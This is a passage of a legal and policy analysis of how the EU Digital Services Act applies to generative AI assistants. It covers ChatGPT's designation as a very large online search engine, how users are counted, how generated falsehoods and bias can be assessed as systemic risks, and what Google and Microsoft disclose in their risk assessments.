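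The *Verfassungsblog* article defends a functional reading on broader grounds. It argues that the DSA is a risk-based law and that assistants are displacing traditional search, with publishers expecting their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. It also cites the December 2025 decision fining X €120 million, in which the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider".

These grounds are weaker than the text of the definition. The decision on X concerned the meaning of a different word. A service's risks cannot determine its category, because the Commission designates a service based on its category and number of users, and the provider assesses the risks afterwards. Under Recital 29, whether a service counts as conduit, caching or hosting depends "solely" on its technical functionalities. A functional reading works best where the wording allows it, as the phrase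 "any format" does.

### The best case against the search-engine reading

Marco Bassini of Tilburg University sets out the main difficulty in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published by Il Sole 24 Ore. The law on intermediaries presupposes a provider that remains essentially neutral towards content produced by others. Traditional search engines fit this model, but an assistant mostly returns new text from the provider's own system, which may be closer to editorial activity than to compiling other people's content. Bassini leaves open whether the designation is sound, but the objection has support in the text of the DSA.

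Article 3(j) defines a search engine as "an intermediary service", and Article 3(g) lists only three kinds of intermediary service. Apart from network access, all of them involve information that a recipient provides. If an assistant's answers are not information provided by a recipient, the assistant is not an intermediary service and cannot be a search engine. The phrase "any format" in Article 3(j) does not change this, because it describes the results of a service that must already qualify as an intermediary.

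Taken literally, this reasoning would also exclude Google Search, whose users do not provide the web pages it lists. Botero Arcila had observed that search engines "don't fit squarely" into any of the three kinds. Yet the DSA imposes duties on very large search engines by name, so the legislators must have thought that it covered them. During the negotiations the Council, which represents the Member States, proposed listing search engines separately and giving them the same liability protection as caching services. The final text does not list them separately. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines belong under hosting, but the legislators may have left the matter open. Recital 28 includes search engines among the services that can benefit from the liability exemptions "to the extent that" they qualify as conduit, caching or hosting.

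Under Recital 18 of the Digital Services Act, the liability exemption does not cover information that comes from "the provider of the intermediary service itself". This implies that an intermediary can publish its own text and still be an intermediary. The company may be liable for that text, but the regulation still applies to its service.

How far this reply goes depends on whether the service searches the web. With search on, ChatGPT finds, selects and links to pages that other people have published. That is a real intermediary function even if ChatGPT writes the summary itself, so Bassini's objection is fairly weak in this mode. The objection is strong when search is off, because ChatGPT then retrieves no third-party pages.

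### Counting the users of a search engine that writes

The Commission can designate a service only if it has enough users, and the DSA's definition of a search engine's users causes another problem. Article 3(q) defines an active recipient of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". Indexing means collecting and organising web pages in advance so that a search can find them quickly, and the DSA's definition of a search engine does not mention it.

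When ChatGPT searches the web, its answer contains links to indexed pages and sentences based on them, so the reader probably qualifies. An answer produced without searching contains nothing from an index in the usual sense. Lorente and Gardhouse treat the model's stored knowledge as equivalent to an index, and they would count all ChatGPT users because ChatGPT decides when to search. They quote the provision as "indexed or presented", which would help their case, but the regulation's wording is "indexed and presented".

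Recital 77 suggests a wider count, since it covers people who "view information" on a search engine's interface. Under the recital, providers should also count each person only once where possible. OpenAI counts the users of its "online search features", so someone who asks 20 questions in a month should count once if any of them leads to a web search, and not at all if none does.

The choice of method no longer matters for ChatGPT, because its search users alone far exceed the threshold, but it could matter for a smaller rival. Suppose an assistant has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and 35 million of them receive at least one answer based on a web search. It would be below the 45 million threshold under OpenAI's method but above it under Lorente and Gardhouse's. The provider could also lower its count by making the assistant search less often. That would be an unfortunate incentive,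 since Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy on news questions fell sharply without web search.

### How ChatGPT became a very large search engine

OpenAI has published user figures for ChatGPT search every six months. The number first came close to the threshold in the period to March 2025, when it rose from 11.2 million in the previous period to 41.3 million, according to Search Engine Land.

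| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission replied that it was assessing the information. It stressed then that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a service the Commission had already designated, which left open how the DSA would apply to a stand-alone assistant. The Commission hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online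 Platform*.

The Commission was still examining the case when OpenAI published its next figure for ChatGPT search users, about 159 million, on 27 April 2026 (Brandstätter 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models had to be analysed on a "case-by-case basis" (The News, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI said only that it had published the figure in line with its existing obligations.

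The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, just over ten months after the figure of 120.4 million appeared. It was the first generative AI service in the DSA's highest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The Commission's short published reasoning describes ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". ChatGPT was already subject to the general obligations for search engines, according to the Commission's press release, which the European American Chamber of Commerce New York reprinted.

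"Hybrid" can mean different things. Lorente and Gardhouse see ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine and online platform. The Commission's reasoning mentions web search and conversation but no platform features, although on the same day it designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users disseminate content to the public. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, identifies three functions in ChatGPT: search engine, platform and something like a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for the publisher function, which is usually the source of false sentences in its answers.

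ChatGPT's reach was well above the threshold for months before the Commission acted, and the Commission had only to decide the service's label. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* therefore goes too far in interpreting the decision as a sign that risk and reach now matter more than a service's label.

OpenAI has four months to comply with the extra duties, and the European Commission says this period ends "by January 2027". But Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* gives the end of November, only three months after the decision, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* gives the end of December.

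Companies can contest a designation before the EU courts, as Amazon and Zalando did. OpenAI does not appear to have announced such a case. Its DSA help page contains the newer figure of 185.6 million but no comment on the designation.

### Whether chat without search is covered

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the user figures behind the decision were for ChatGPT search. Bassini notes this mismatch and asks whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the search features or to the whole service. The answer may be in the full text of the decision, which the Commission did not publish with the announcement.

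According to The Next Web, Politico reporters Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck read the designation narrowly. They thought a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even if it includes false claims. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, also said that risks from the chatbot itself fall outside the strictest obligations. She called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and asked the Commission to clarify how the rules apply to the rest of the service.

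Recital 15 supports the narrow reading if search and chat are separate services. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. That is a precedent for designating a product because of one of its functions. But a Snapchat user chooses between posting publicly and writing to a friend, while a ChatGPT user types every question into the same box and the software often decides whether to search.

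The risk assessment under Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be a related system of ChatGPT search. OpenAI would then have to consider errors the model makes without searching, even if the Commission had designated only the search engine.

The choice between searching and answering without a search may be part of the search engine's design. For example, ChatGPT might recognise a question about a registration deadline but make up a date instead of searching. It would be odd if the DSA covered a bad search but not a failure to search, especially since a provider could then escape its duties by searching less. This argument is convincing for factual questions that a search could have answered, but less so for a long conversation about political values or a story that a user asks the model to make up. The Commission's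 first requests for information to OpenAI may show how broadly it interprets its decision.

### Other assistants

ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the highest tier, so by 31 August 2026 the Commission had not designated the Gemini app, Meta AI, Claude, Perplexity or Mistral's Le Chat in their own right. All five offer web search, and the reasoning for ChatGPT would seem to make each an online search engine. Their providers would then have to publish EU user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission could designate any service that reached 45 million users.

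An assistant inside another service can reach the highest tier without a designation of its own. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, AI systems that a company embeds in a designated platform or search engine fall under the DSA's risk-management rules. This covers the AI summaries in Google Search, for example, because the Commission has designated Google Search. The Gemini app is a different product, and whether it counts as part of the search engine is a separate question. The same distinction applies to Meta AI, which is available inside Facebook and Instagram and in its own app. The same model could therefore fall into different tiers of the DSA depending on which app a person uses.

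### One wrong date in five products

Suppose five assistants each tell a voter that registration closes a week later than it does. The error is lawful in all five cases, so no layer of the DSA requires the company to remove the sentence. The layers differ in whether the company must assess and reduce the risk of such errors.

| Where the wrong date appears | Legal category | Layer of the DSA that applies |
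|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with search | Designated online search engine | VLOSE duties from January 2027; until then, the general duties |
| ChatGPT without search | Disputed | VLOSE duties if the designation or the phrase "related systems" covers it; otherwise probably none for the answer |
| Copilot Search in Bing | Part of a designated online search engine | VLOSE duties, already in force |
| Grok in a public reply on X | Part of a designated online platform | VLOP duties, already in force |
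| A small stand-alone assistant | With search, an online search engine below the threshold; without it, probably not an intermediary service | With search, the general duties only; without it, probably none for the answer |

The voter may not be able to tell the first two cases apart. If the answer has links, ChatGPT probably searched, but if the voter sees only a date, they may not know whether it did. A researcher would need a record of whether ChatGPT ran a search to attribute the error to one mode.

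Copilot Search is the clearest case because the Commission designated Bing in 2023 and recital 118 covers this situation. Microsoft therefore has to include the wrong date in its assessment of Bing's risks, whether Copilot copied it from an old page or invented it. If the voter had used Microsoft's separate Copilot app, the legal position would be less certain, as it is for the Gemini app.

Grok's reply is public, so thousands of people who never asked the question can read it. The reply still fits the definition of platform content poorly, because the user who mentioned Grok provided only a question. But X must assess risks from the design and functioning of its whole designated service, whether or not the reply meets that definition, and Grok is part of how X functions. If another user copies the date from the reply into a new post, that post is ordinary user content.

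A small assistant with search has the general duties of an intermediary, such as providing a contact point for authorities. Whether it also needs a channel for reports of illegal content depends on whether search engines, or stored prompts, count as hosting, which is unresolved. Either way, its provider would not have to examine how often it misleads voters. A small assistant without search may have no DSA duties for its answers at all, even though a model that cannot look up a deadline is more likely to get it wrong.

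## Assessing generated falsehoods as a systemic risk

OpenAI has to complete its first risk assessment of ChatGPT by January 2027, when the extra duties for very large search engines begin to apply to it. Article 34 of the DSA sets out what the assessment must cover. Its drafters had posts, feeds and search results in mind, but its wording also covers many of the falsehoods an assistant writes itself. Measuring these is harder, because there is no single false item with readers to count.

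### What the provider must assess, and when

Under Article 34(1), a provider must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU. The risks can stem from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, or from the way people use the service. Generated falsehoods can fall into any of the four classes of risk:

- Point (a), illegal content: a defamatory claim that spreads through the service.
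- Point (b), fundamental rights such as private life, consumer protection and media pluralism: an invented accusation against a private individual.
- Point (c), civic discourse, elections and public security: a wrong registration deadline.
- Point (d), which includes public health, minors and well-being: false advice about vaccines.

Article 34(2) lists five factors that the provider must consider for every class. They suit a social network better than an assistant.

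| Factor | On a social network | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender and other algorithmic systems | The ranking of posts in a feed | The language model, the choice of sources and the decision whether to search |
| Content moderation | Removing or labelling users' posts | Refusing requests and removing shared chats; it hardly fits the assistant's own answers |
| Terms and conditions | Rules on what users may post | Rules on what users may request; an invented date breaks none of them |
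| Advertising systems | The targeting of advertisements | Advertisements shown with answers |
| Data practices | Profiling of users | Training data and stored conversations |

A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

The provider must also examine intentional manipulation of its service, which could include websites that propagandists build for assistants to retrieve. It must consider regional and linguistic differences too, including those specific to one Member State. Testing ChatGPT in English would therefore be a poor way to assess the answers it gives voters in Estonia.

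After the first assessment, the provider must repeat it at least once a year. It must keep the supporting documents, such as data from tests of its algorithms (recital 85), for at least three years. A provider that tests its assistant only once a year may notice changes late. In the year to August 2025, assistants stopped declining NewsGuard's questions and repeated false claims almost twice as often.

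The DSA also requires a provider to carry out an assessment before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, which could close this gap. Web search was clearly a new functionality when OpenAI added it to ChatGPT. A new model behind the same chat window is less clearly one, because users see the same functions, even though the error rate may be quite different. The DSA defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact". The purpose of the rule supports applying it to a major change of model, but a provider could argue that it had only updated an existing feature.

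### Harm without dissemination

Only point (a) mentions dissemination. The other three points refer to "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" and do not require that a falsehood reach the public. Ten thousand answers with a wrong deadline can therefore be a risk to an electoral process, even if only one person reads each answer.

Other parts of the DSA support this reading. Recital 83 mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions as a source of risk under point (d), and such design can harm people without any false or illegal content. The Commission has pursued Meta under the DSA over addictive design aimed at children, according to The Next Web, so this part of the law is already in use.

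The inclusion of search engines supports the same conclusion. A page of search results also goes only to the person who typed the query, yet Article 34 explicitly applies to very large search engines. Recital 75 justifies their duties by their role in "locating and making information retrievable online". If private delivery excluded a risk from Article 34, much of what a search engine does would fall outside it.

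When the European Commission designated ChatGPT, it summarised the duty in similar terms, as covering the dissemination of illegal content and negative effects on minors, well-being, fundamental rights, electoral processes and public security.

One objection to this reading is that it has no limit, since every wrong answer has some negative effect. The word "systemic" must exclude something, but the DSA does not define it. Recital 79 gives some guidance. Providers should consider the severity and probability of an effect, and could assess whether it might reach a large number of people, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. A fault that gives thousands of voters the wrong election date may well meet this description, because people who miss the election as a result cannot vote in it afterwards.

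### Recital 84 and the assumption of an existing falsehood

Recital 84 supports both a broad and a narrow reading. It covers all relevant algorithmic systems, including language models, and lawful information, such as a wrong registration deadline. But it also calls for attention to uses that "disseminate or amplify" misleading content, which implies that the content already exists.

That phrase fits some of an assistant's errors. If ChatGPT finds a false claim on one propaganda site and repeats it to thousands of users, it amplifies the claim in the ordinary sense of the word. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore connect the recital with how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. But if ChatGPT invents a date, there is no earlier claim to amplify.

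The recital still does not exclude invented dates. It calls for "particular attention" to dissemination and amplification, which allows for other causes, and a recital cannot narrow the article it explains. It also says providers should assess how their service's design and functioning contribute to the risks, in addition to manipulation by others.

Official reports have so far concentrated on dissemination. The European Board for Digital Services publishes an annual overview of the most prominent systemic risks. One of these reports identifies "large-scale dissemination of false or misleading content" as the source of risks to elections, according to *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* by EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations. EFCSN's *Elections, health, scams* (2026) notes that the second annual report treats disinformation as a recurring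 risk.

A provider might cite such passages to argue that private answers do not count. The passages are weak evidence for that, because they summarise what providers and civil society groups had reported before the Commission designated any stand-alone assistant, and a risk's absence from those reports does not show that the law excludes it. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, calls it largely a descriptive compilation that fails to deliver the DSA's risk-based approach.

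### The model as a "related system"

Whether Article 34 covers the language model depends on what the model is doing. When ChatGPT searches the web and writes an answer from the results, the model is part of how the search engine functions. OpenAI must then assess misread pages, altered quotations and invented details, even if the model is not one of the search engine's "related systems".

The phrase "related systems" matters when ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that chat is a related system of the search engine, and this view has some support. Chat and search share an interface, and if the same model serves both, a tendency to guess will cause errors in both. The word "including" before "algorithmic systems" also suggests that the legislators wanted a broad category.

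However, the DSA's examples of relevant systems are recommender and advertising systems, which are components of the service they belong to. If anything, ChatGPT's search function is a component of the chat product, rather than the other way round. The risk must also stem from the service and its related systems, and a provider could argue that an error in a conversation without any search has nothing to do with its search engine. On that view, sharing a model is not enough to make two systems related, because otherwise a company's unrelated products could all become related systems merely by using the same model.

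The objection is weakest where ChatGPT should have searched and did not, since how it decides when to search is arguably part of the search engine's design. Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that, even if chat is not a related system, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model's design, from its training data to the ranking of its output, affects the information people receive. OpenAI would have to test the model for its search role anyway, and many of the faults it found would also affect answers without search.

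### When hallucinations become systemic

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, place hallucinations in two of the DSA's classes of systemic risk: false statements about candidates or voting procedures under point (c), and false statements about individuals under point (b). They add that the DSA covers these risks only when a very large platform or search engine integrates generative AI into its service.

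The condition correctly states who has the duty, but its practical effect changed when ChatGPT was designated. The paper includes ChatGPT's search function among its examples of integration, and it supported ChatGPT's designation while the Commission was still considering it. ChatGPT has itself been the designated service since August 2026, so OpenAI can't avoid the duty by pointing out that no social network has embedded its model. The condition still leaves out smaller stand-alone assistants.

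Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding when a risk is systemic: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets a failure spread. They exclude isolated errors such as a wrong birthday. In their view, even ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children may not qualify if such cases remain rare. Hallucinations become systemic when they damage a society's information on a large scale, for example by eroding trust in sources or the shared facts on which public debate depends.

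Wrong voter registration deadlines meet some of these criteria more easily than others. Millions of people use the same model, so a single fault can affect many of them, and a missed deadline cannot be undone for that election. It is less certain that the harm is collective. Errors spread randomly across the electorate may cause only many individual harms, but if they mainly affect speakers of one language, that group loses representation, which is a harm beyond the individual losses.

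The DSA requires less here than the proposed criteria do. Recital 79 mentions harm to a large number of people and does not require a further collective harm. A provider should therefore not dismiss wrong deadlines just because it cannot show that they damaged trust in the whole election.

The criteria are a scholarly proposal, and other researchers doubt that "systemic risk" gives enough guidance. Hacker and colleagues report the criticism that the DSA's open list leaves its interpretation subject to political pressure and negotiation with providers. They still think the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act, which ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That definition fits hallucinations poorly, because more advanced models generally hallucinate less.

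### Accurate answers that mislead

An assessment that looked only for factual errors would miss other ways answers can mislead. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox" in which efforts to make assistants more accurate may increase harm by making users trust them too much. Their classification of hallucinations covers flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus as well as invented facts.

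An assistant could become more accurate and still mislead more people if users check its answers less often. Suppose 10% of its answers are wrong and users accept 40% of the wrong ones without checking. Four answers in 100 then mislead someone. If the provider cuts the error rate to 6%, but users grow more trusting and accept 80% of the wrong answers, the number rises to 4.8 in 100.

These figures are invented, and the effect depends on trust rising faster than errors fall. If users still accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, the improvement would reduce the number misled to 2.4 in 100. Li and colleagues accept that accuracy is worth improving, but they object to treating it as the main goal of regulation.

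Accuracy is the right place to start when assessing an answer about a registration deadline, but it isn't always enough. A correct date is far better for the voter than a wrong one with caveats. However, an assistant might give the correct deadline for residents and fail to mention that citizens living abroad have an earlier one. A checker would mark the date as correct, but a citizen abroad could still miss the deadline. Article 34 can cover this case because it concerns negative effects and contains no accuracy standard. An assessor would have to consider what the voter needed to know as well as whether the answer was true.

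### Bias that is neither true nor false

Political bias is harder to fit into an assessment. In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) define communication bias as the systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives in a model's output. It can occur in statements that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. They argue that the DSA and the AI Act address it only as a by-product of other rules, and that the DSA mainly manages harmful output after it has been produced.

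That description fits notices of illegal content better than it fits Article 34, which requires providers to assess risks before launching critical features and to examine design as well as output. Points (b) to (d) do not limit the assessment to false statements. But Kuenzler and Schmid are right that no provision mentions this kind of bias, which leaves providers room to ignore it.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such bias might arise and spread. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts, using human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers trained to recognise a text's stance then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models often shifted the opinion in a consistent direction, for example towards gun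 control and against atheism.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of a social network. Each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the opinions they see from others, which an AI system has altered. In a simplified version, where the AI alters everyone's posts and all users are equally stubborn, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's initial shift multiplied by

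(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Here λ is the weight people give to their original view, and m is the share of an opinion that survives the AI's edit. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the amplification factor is about 1.6, so an initial shift of 0.04 on the scale grows to about 0.064. The shift grows because people respond to altered posts, and the AI then alters their responses too. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used AI to edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. A large ratio can still mean a small change if the initial shift was tiny.

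In their third test, Tsirtsis and colleagues studied Grok, an assistant inside a designated platform, X. They used X's published instructions to recreate its "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok for context, and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Another AI model classified the resulting 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it.

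The researchers removed each of X's four guidelines in turn to find the cause. When they removed the guideline for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. This is useful to an assessor because it links an effect on political information to a specific design choice that X could change. But the test covered one topic and posts from 2016, and it did not measure whether Grok's explanations changed anyone's mind.

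Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a court would treat such bias as a systemic risk under the DSA. They argue that biased output need not be false or misleading, and that research has not yet established that it harms civic discourse or voting. The first reason is weak, because Article 34 does not require a falsehood. The second is stronger. Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects, so a provider need not wait for proof of harm, and under recital 90 it should use the best available scientific insights. But a simulated shift in opinion does not establish that an effect on an election is foreseeable.

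More research may not solve the problem of measuring bias in answers about subjects such as abortion, because there is no agreed neutral point to measure from. This makes bias harder to assess than an error about a registration deadline, which has a correct answer. If the Commission demanded a particular balance of arguments, it would itself be influencing political debate. It would be safer to ask X to test how its instructions affect Grok's treatment of opposing views, and to explain any difference.

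### 318,000 wrong answers and one false post

A rough calculation shows why wrong answers are difficult to assess even when the facts are clear. Take OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT search, as Search Engine Journal reports it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of them ask one question about an election in a given month and that 10% of the answers are wrong:

159.1 million × 0.02 × 0.10 = 318,200 wrong answers.

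Now suppose a false post about the same election gets 318,200 views on a social network. The post has a URL, and the platform counts its views. Fact-checkers can find it, and the platform can attach a label that all later viewers will see. Researchers can trace how the post spread and compare it with others.

The wrong answers do not appear at a single URL, and outsiders cannot see them unless users publish them. OpenAI may have the conversations in its logs, but the logs do not mark which answers are wrong. To find every error, OpenAI would have to identify about 3.2 million election questions among its other conversations and check each answer against the relevant country's rules.

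False answers that an assistant gives in separate conversations may reach as many people as a viral post, but an assessment based on viral posts would miss them. A provider could truthfully report no widely shared falsehoods about an election even though its assistant had misinformed hundreds of thousands of people.

The estimate depends on the share of users who asked an election question and the share of answers that were wrong. If 0.5% of users asked and 3% of the answers were wrong, there would be about 24,000 wrong answers. With 5% asking and 20% wrong, there would be about 1.6 million. The highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest, and none of these percentages can be ruled out without data.

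### What an assessor would have to measure

The provider can estimate how many answers are wrong by checking a random sample. If the true error rate is about 10%, a sample of roughly 3,500 answers gives an estimate within about one percentage point, at the 95% confidence level. Doing this separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 83,000 answers. That is a lot of checking, but a large company could do it, particularly if electoral authorities supply the correct rules.

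Each language and topic should be sampled separately because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of election questions wrong in most languages but 40% wrong in a few small ones. If those small languages account for 5% of the questions, the overall error rate is only 6.75%. Similarly, an assistant may be reliable on the date of an election but unreliable on postal voting.

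The assessor also needs to know how many people ask each kind of question, which outside tests cannot measure. The provider can estimate these numbers from its logs by classifying questions automatically and having people check a sample. It should also record whether the assistant searched the web before each answer, since the legal dispute about chat without search may depend on this.

The provider then needs to weight the error counts by severity. Giving a voter a registration deadline that is a week too late can make them lose their vote, whereas a date that is a week too early only makes them hurry. If a third of the 318,200 wrong answers gave a date that was too late, and a fifth of those voters relied on it, about 21,000 people could miss the deadline. This number would be small across the whole EU, but in one small constituency it could exceed the winning margin. The DSA sets no numerical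 threshold for systemic risk, so the provider has to justify its judgement.

The provider could learn how many voters rely on an answer only by asking them. Recital 90 recommends that providers test their assumptions with the groups most affected, for example through surveys and focus groups.

Whether the harm from a false answer can be reversed depends on when the error is found. If OpenAI discovers six weeks before voter registration closes that its assistant has been giving the wrong deadline, voters still have time to learn the right one, but a discovery the day after the deadline is too late to help anyone in that election. A yearly error rate doesn't show this difference, so an assessor would need new measurements before each major election, in the languages and countries concerned.

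Article 34 requires a provider to assess "any" negative effects and does not let it offset them against benefits, even if voters would have made more mistakes without its assistant. A provider who makes that argument may be right, since assistants failed less often than ordinary search in NPR's test. The comparison becomes relevant when the provider chooses its response, because a measure that drove voters from a fairly reliable assistant to worse sources would hardly be effective.

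## What companies say in their risk assessments and audits

Providers of the largest services have had to assess their risks every year since 2023, and some of those services now answer questions with generated text. The published reports on these services are the closest precedents for the assessment that OpenAI must complete by January 2027. Google and Microsoft describe in some detail how they try to prevent bad answers but give little evidence of how often bad answers still occur.

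### From assessment to publication

The DSA requires four kinds of document from the provider of a designated service or its auditor.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment report | The provider | The risks found, the measures against them and the consultations held | Yearly, and before launching a feature with a critical impact on the risks |
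| Audit report (Article 37) | An independent auditor | A conclusion on each obligation, with recommendations | At least yearly |
| Audit implementation report | The provider | Its response to the recommendations, with reasons for any it rejects | Within a month of receiving the recommendations |
| Transparency report | The provider | Figures on official orders, content moderation and complaints | Every six months; yearly for services that are not designated |

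The auditor must be independent, but the provider chooses and pays it. For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the service negative.

The Commission and the home state's Digital Services Coordinator receive the first three documents on completion. Article 42 gives the provider three months after receiving the audit report to publish, and the provider may remove confidential information from the public version. The first designated services had to assess their risks by the end of August 2023, but no assessments were public until 19 of the 25 designated services published theirs between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024).

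Google published its 2025 risk assessment in December 2025 and stated on the cover that this was earlier than the DSA required. Google seems to read Article 42 as tying publication to the audit that covers the assessment, and that audit would come a year later. People can use the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for a copy of an assessment before it is published. In one such case the Commission refused, partly because the audit was still under way. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced that this justified a general presumption of secrecy.

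### Where Bing's "Low" rating comes from

In its March 2026 report on Bing under the European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, Microsoft rates Bing's remaining risks for elections and civic discourse, public health and public security as "Low". Microsoft attributes the rating to Bing's second and third yearly risk assessments, from 2024 and 2025, but does not repeat the scores or reasoning behind it.

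Companies usually produce such ratings in two steps. They first estimate the inherent risk, meaning the risk without any safeguards, from the severity and probability of the harm. They then estimate how much their safeguards reduce it, which gives the residual risk. In an invented example that doesn't use Microsoft's scale, a company scores both severity and probability at 4 out of 5, for an inherent risk of 16 out of 25. If it estimates that its safeguards remove three quarters of the risk, the residual score is 4, which it might call low. If it estimates that they remove only a quarter, the score is 12. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the safeguards, and an error rate for generated answers would be one way to check that estimate.

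According to the March report, Bing ranks pages partly by a "quality and credibility" score, based partly on a site's reputation and how well it separates fact from opinion. Microsoft also uses fact-checkers and its own threat analysts for early warning of influence operations. It stresses that users cannot post on Bing or make content go viral there. These are good reasons to expect fewer bad links near the top of the results. They are weaker evidence that generated answers will be accurate, since a model can misread a credible page, and a wrong registration deadline can reach many voters in separate answers without going viral.

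Microsoft adds that it received no notifications about Bing in the second half of 2025 through the Rapid Response System, a channel for flagging urgent problems around elections. That is weak evidence about generated answers, because outsiders can flag a false page that anyone can open, but few will see a wrong answer that Copilot Search gave to one voter.

Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026 gives more detail on the generative features. Bing had about 172 million monthly users in the EU during that period. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories) examine each prompt and flag those that might lead to harmful or misleading results. Bing may then withhold the generated answer, change the subject or show ordinary search results instead. Microsoft tracks the precision of these measures (the share of flagged prompts that should have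 been flagged) and their recall (the share of prompts that should have been flagged that were), along with other metrics, but the report gives no figures for them.

These metrics measure how well Bing recognises risky prompts, so even good figures would not show whether its answers are accurate. A classifier could correctly allow a harmless prompt such as "When does voter registration close?", and the model could still give the wrong date. Bing could avoid some errors by sending all election questions to ordinary search, and the rating would be easier to judge if Microsoft published how often it does so.

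In a footnote to the same report, Microsoft says that Bing's search and generative features do not generally involve "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because no recipient of the service provides the outputs. This is probably right, given the definition, and it explains why errors do not show up in the moderation figures. For example, the 1,817 appeals that Microsoft reports about image and video generation do not measure the accuracy of written answers.

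Bing's AI summaries did poorly in NPR's test, which raises some doubt about a "Low" rating. The result does not disprove the rating, because NPR chose difficult questions and ran the test after both assessments. But Microsoft would need to explain in its next assessment why such failures are rare in normal use, or why they do little harm.

The rating also leaves out a second Microsoft assistant. In an earlier transparency report on Bing, Microsoft (2025) noted that on 1 October 2024 it had launched a consumer service separate from Copilot in Bing. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists a transparency report for "MAI Copilot" among those for services outside the highest tier. A voter who uses both Copilot Search and the separate Copilot app may see little difference between them, but Microsoft has to assess systemic risks only for Copilot Search.

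### Google and "very rare" hallucinations

Google explains its method more fully in its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025. It wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and applied 39 of them to Google Search. For each statement, it estimated the inherent risk, reviewed its safeguards and then determined the residual risk. It concluded that its measures address the highest inherent risks and that some residual risks had fallen since 2024.

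Google discusses AI Overviews in a section of about a page. High-quality web pages must support each summary, and the text must stay close to what those pages contain. Google writes that this makes hallucinations "very rare". It also describes lessons from the earlier launch in the United States and pre-launch adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. The section contains no error rate, test results or separate risk rating for AI Overviews.

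Whether "very rare" is accurate depends on what counts as a hallucination. In the Washington University study of AI Overviews, far more claims lacked support in the cited sources than were fabricated. Google's statement may therefore be true of invented facts but still give too favourable a picture of the summaries as a whole. A summary that repeats last year's deadline from a government page would not count as a hallucination, even though it could cause a voter to miss the current deadline.

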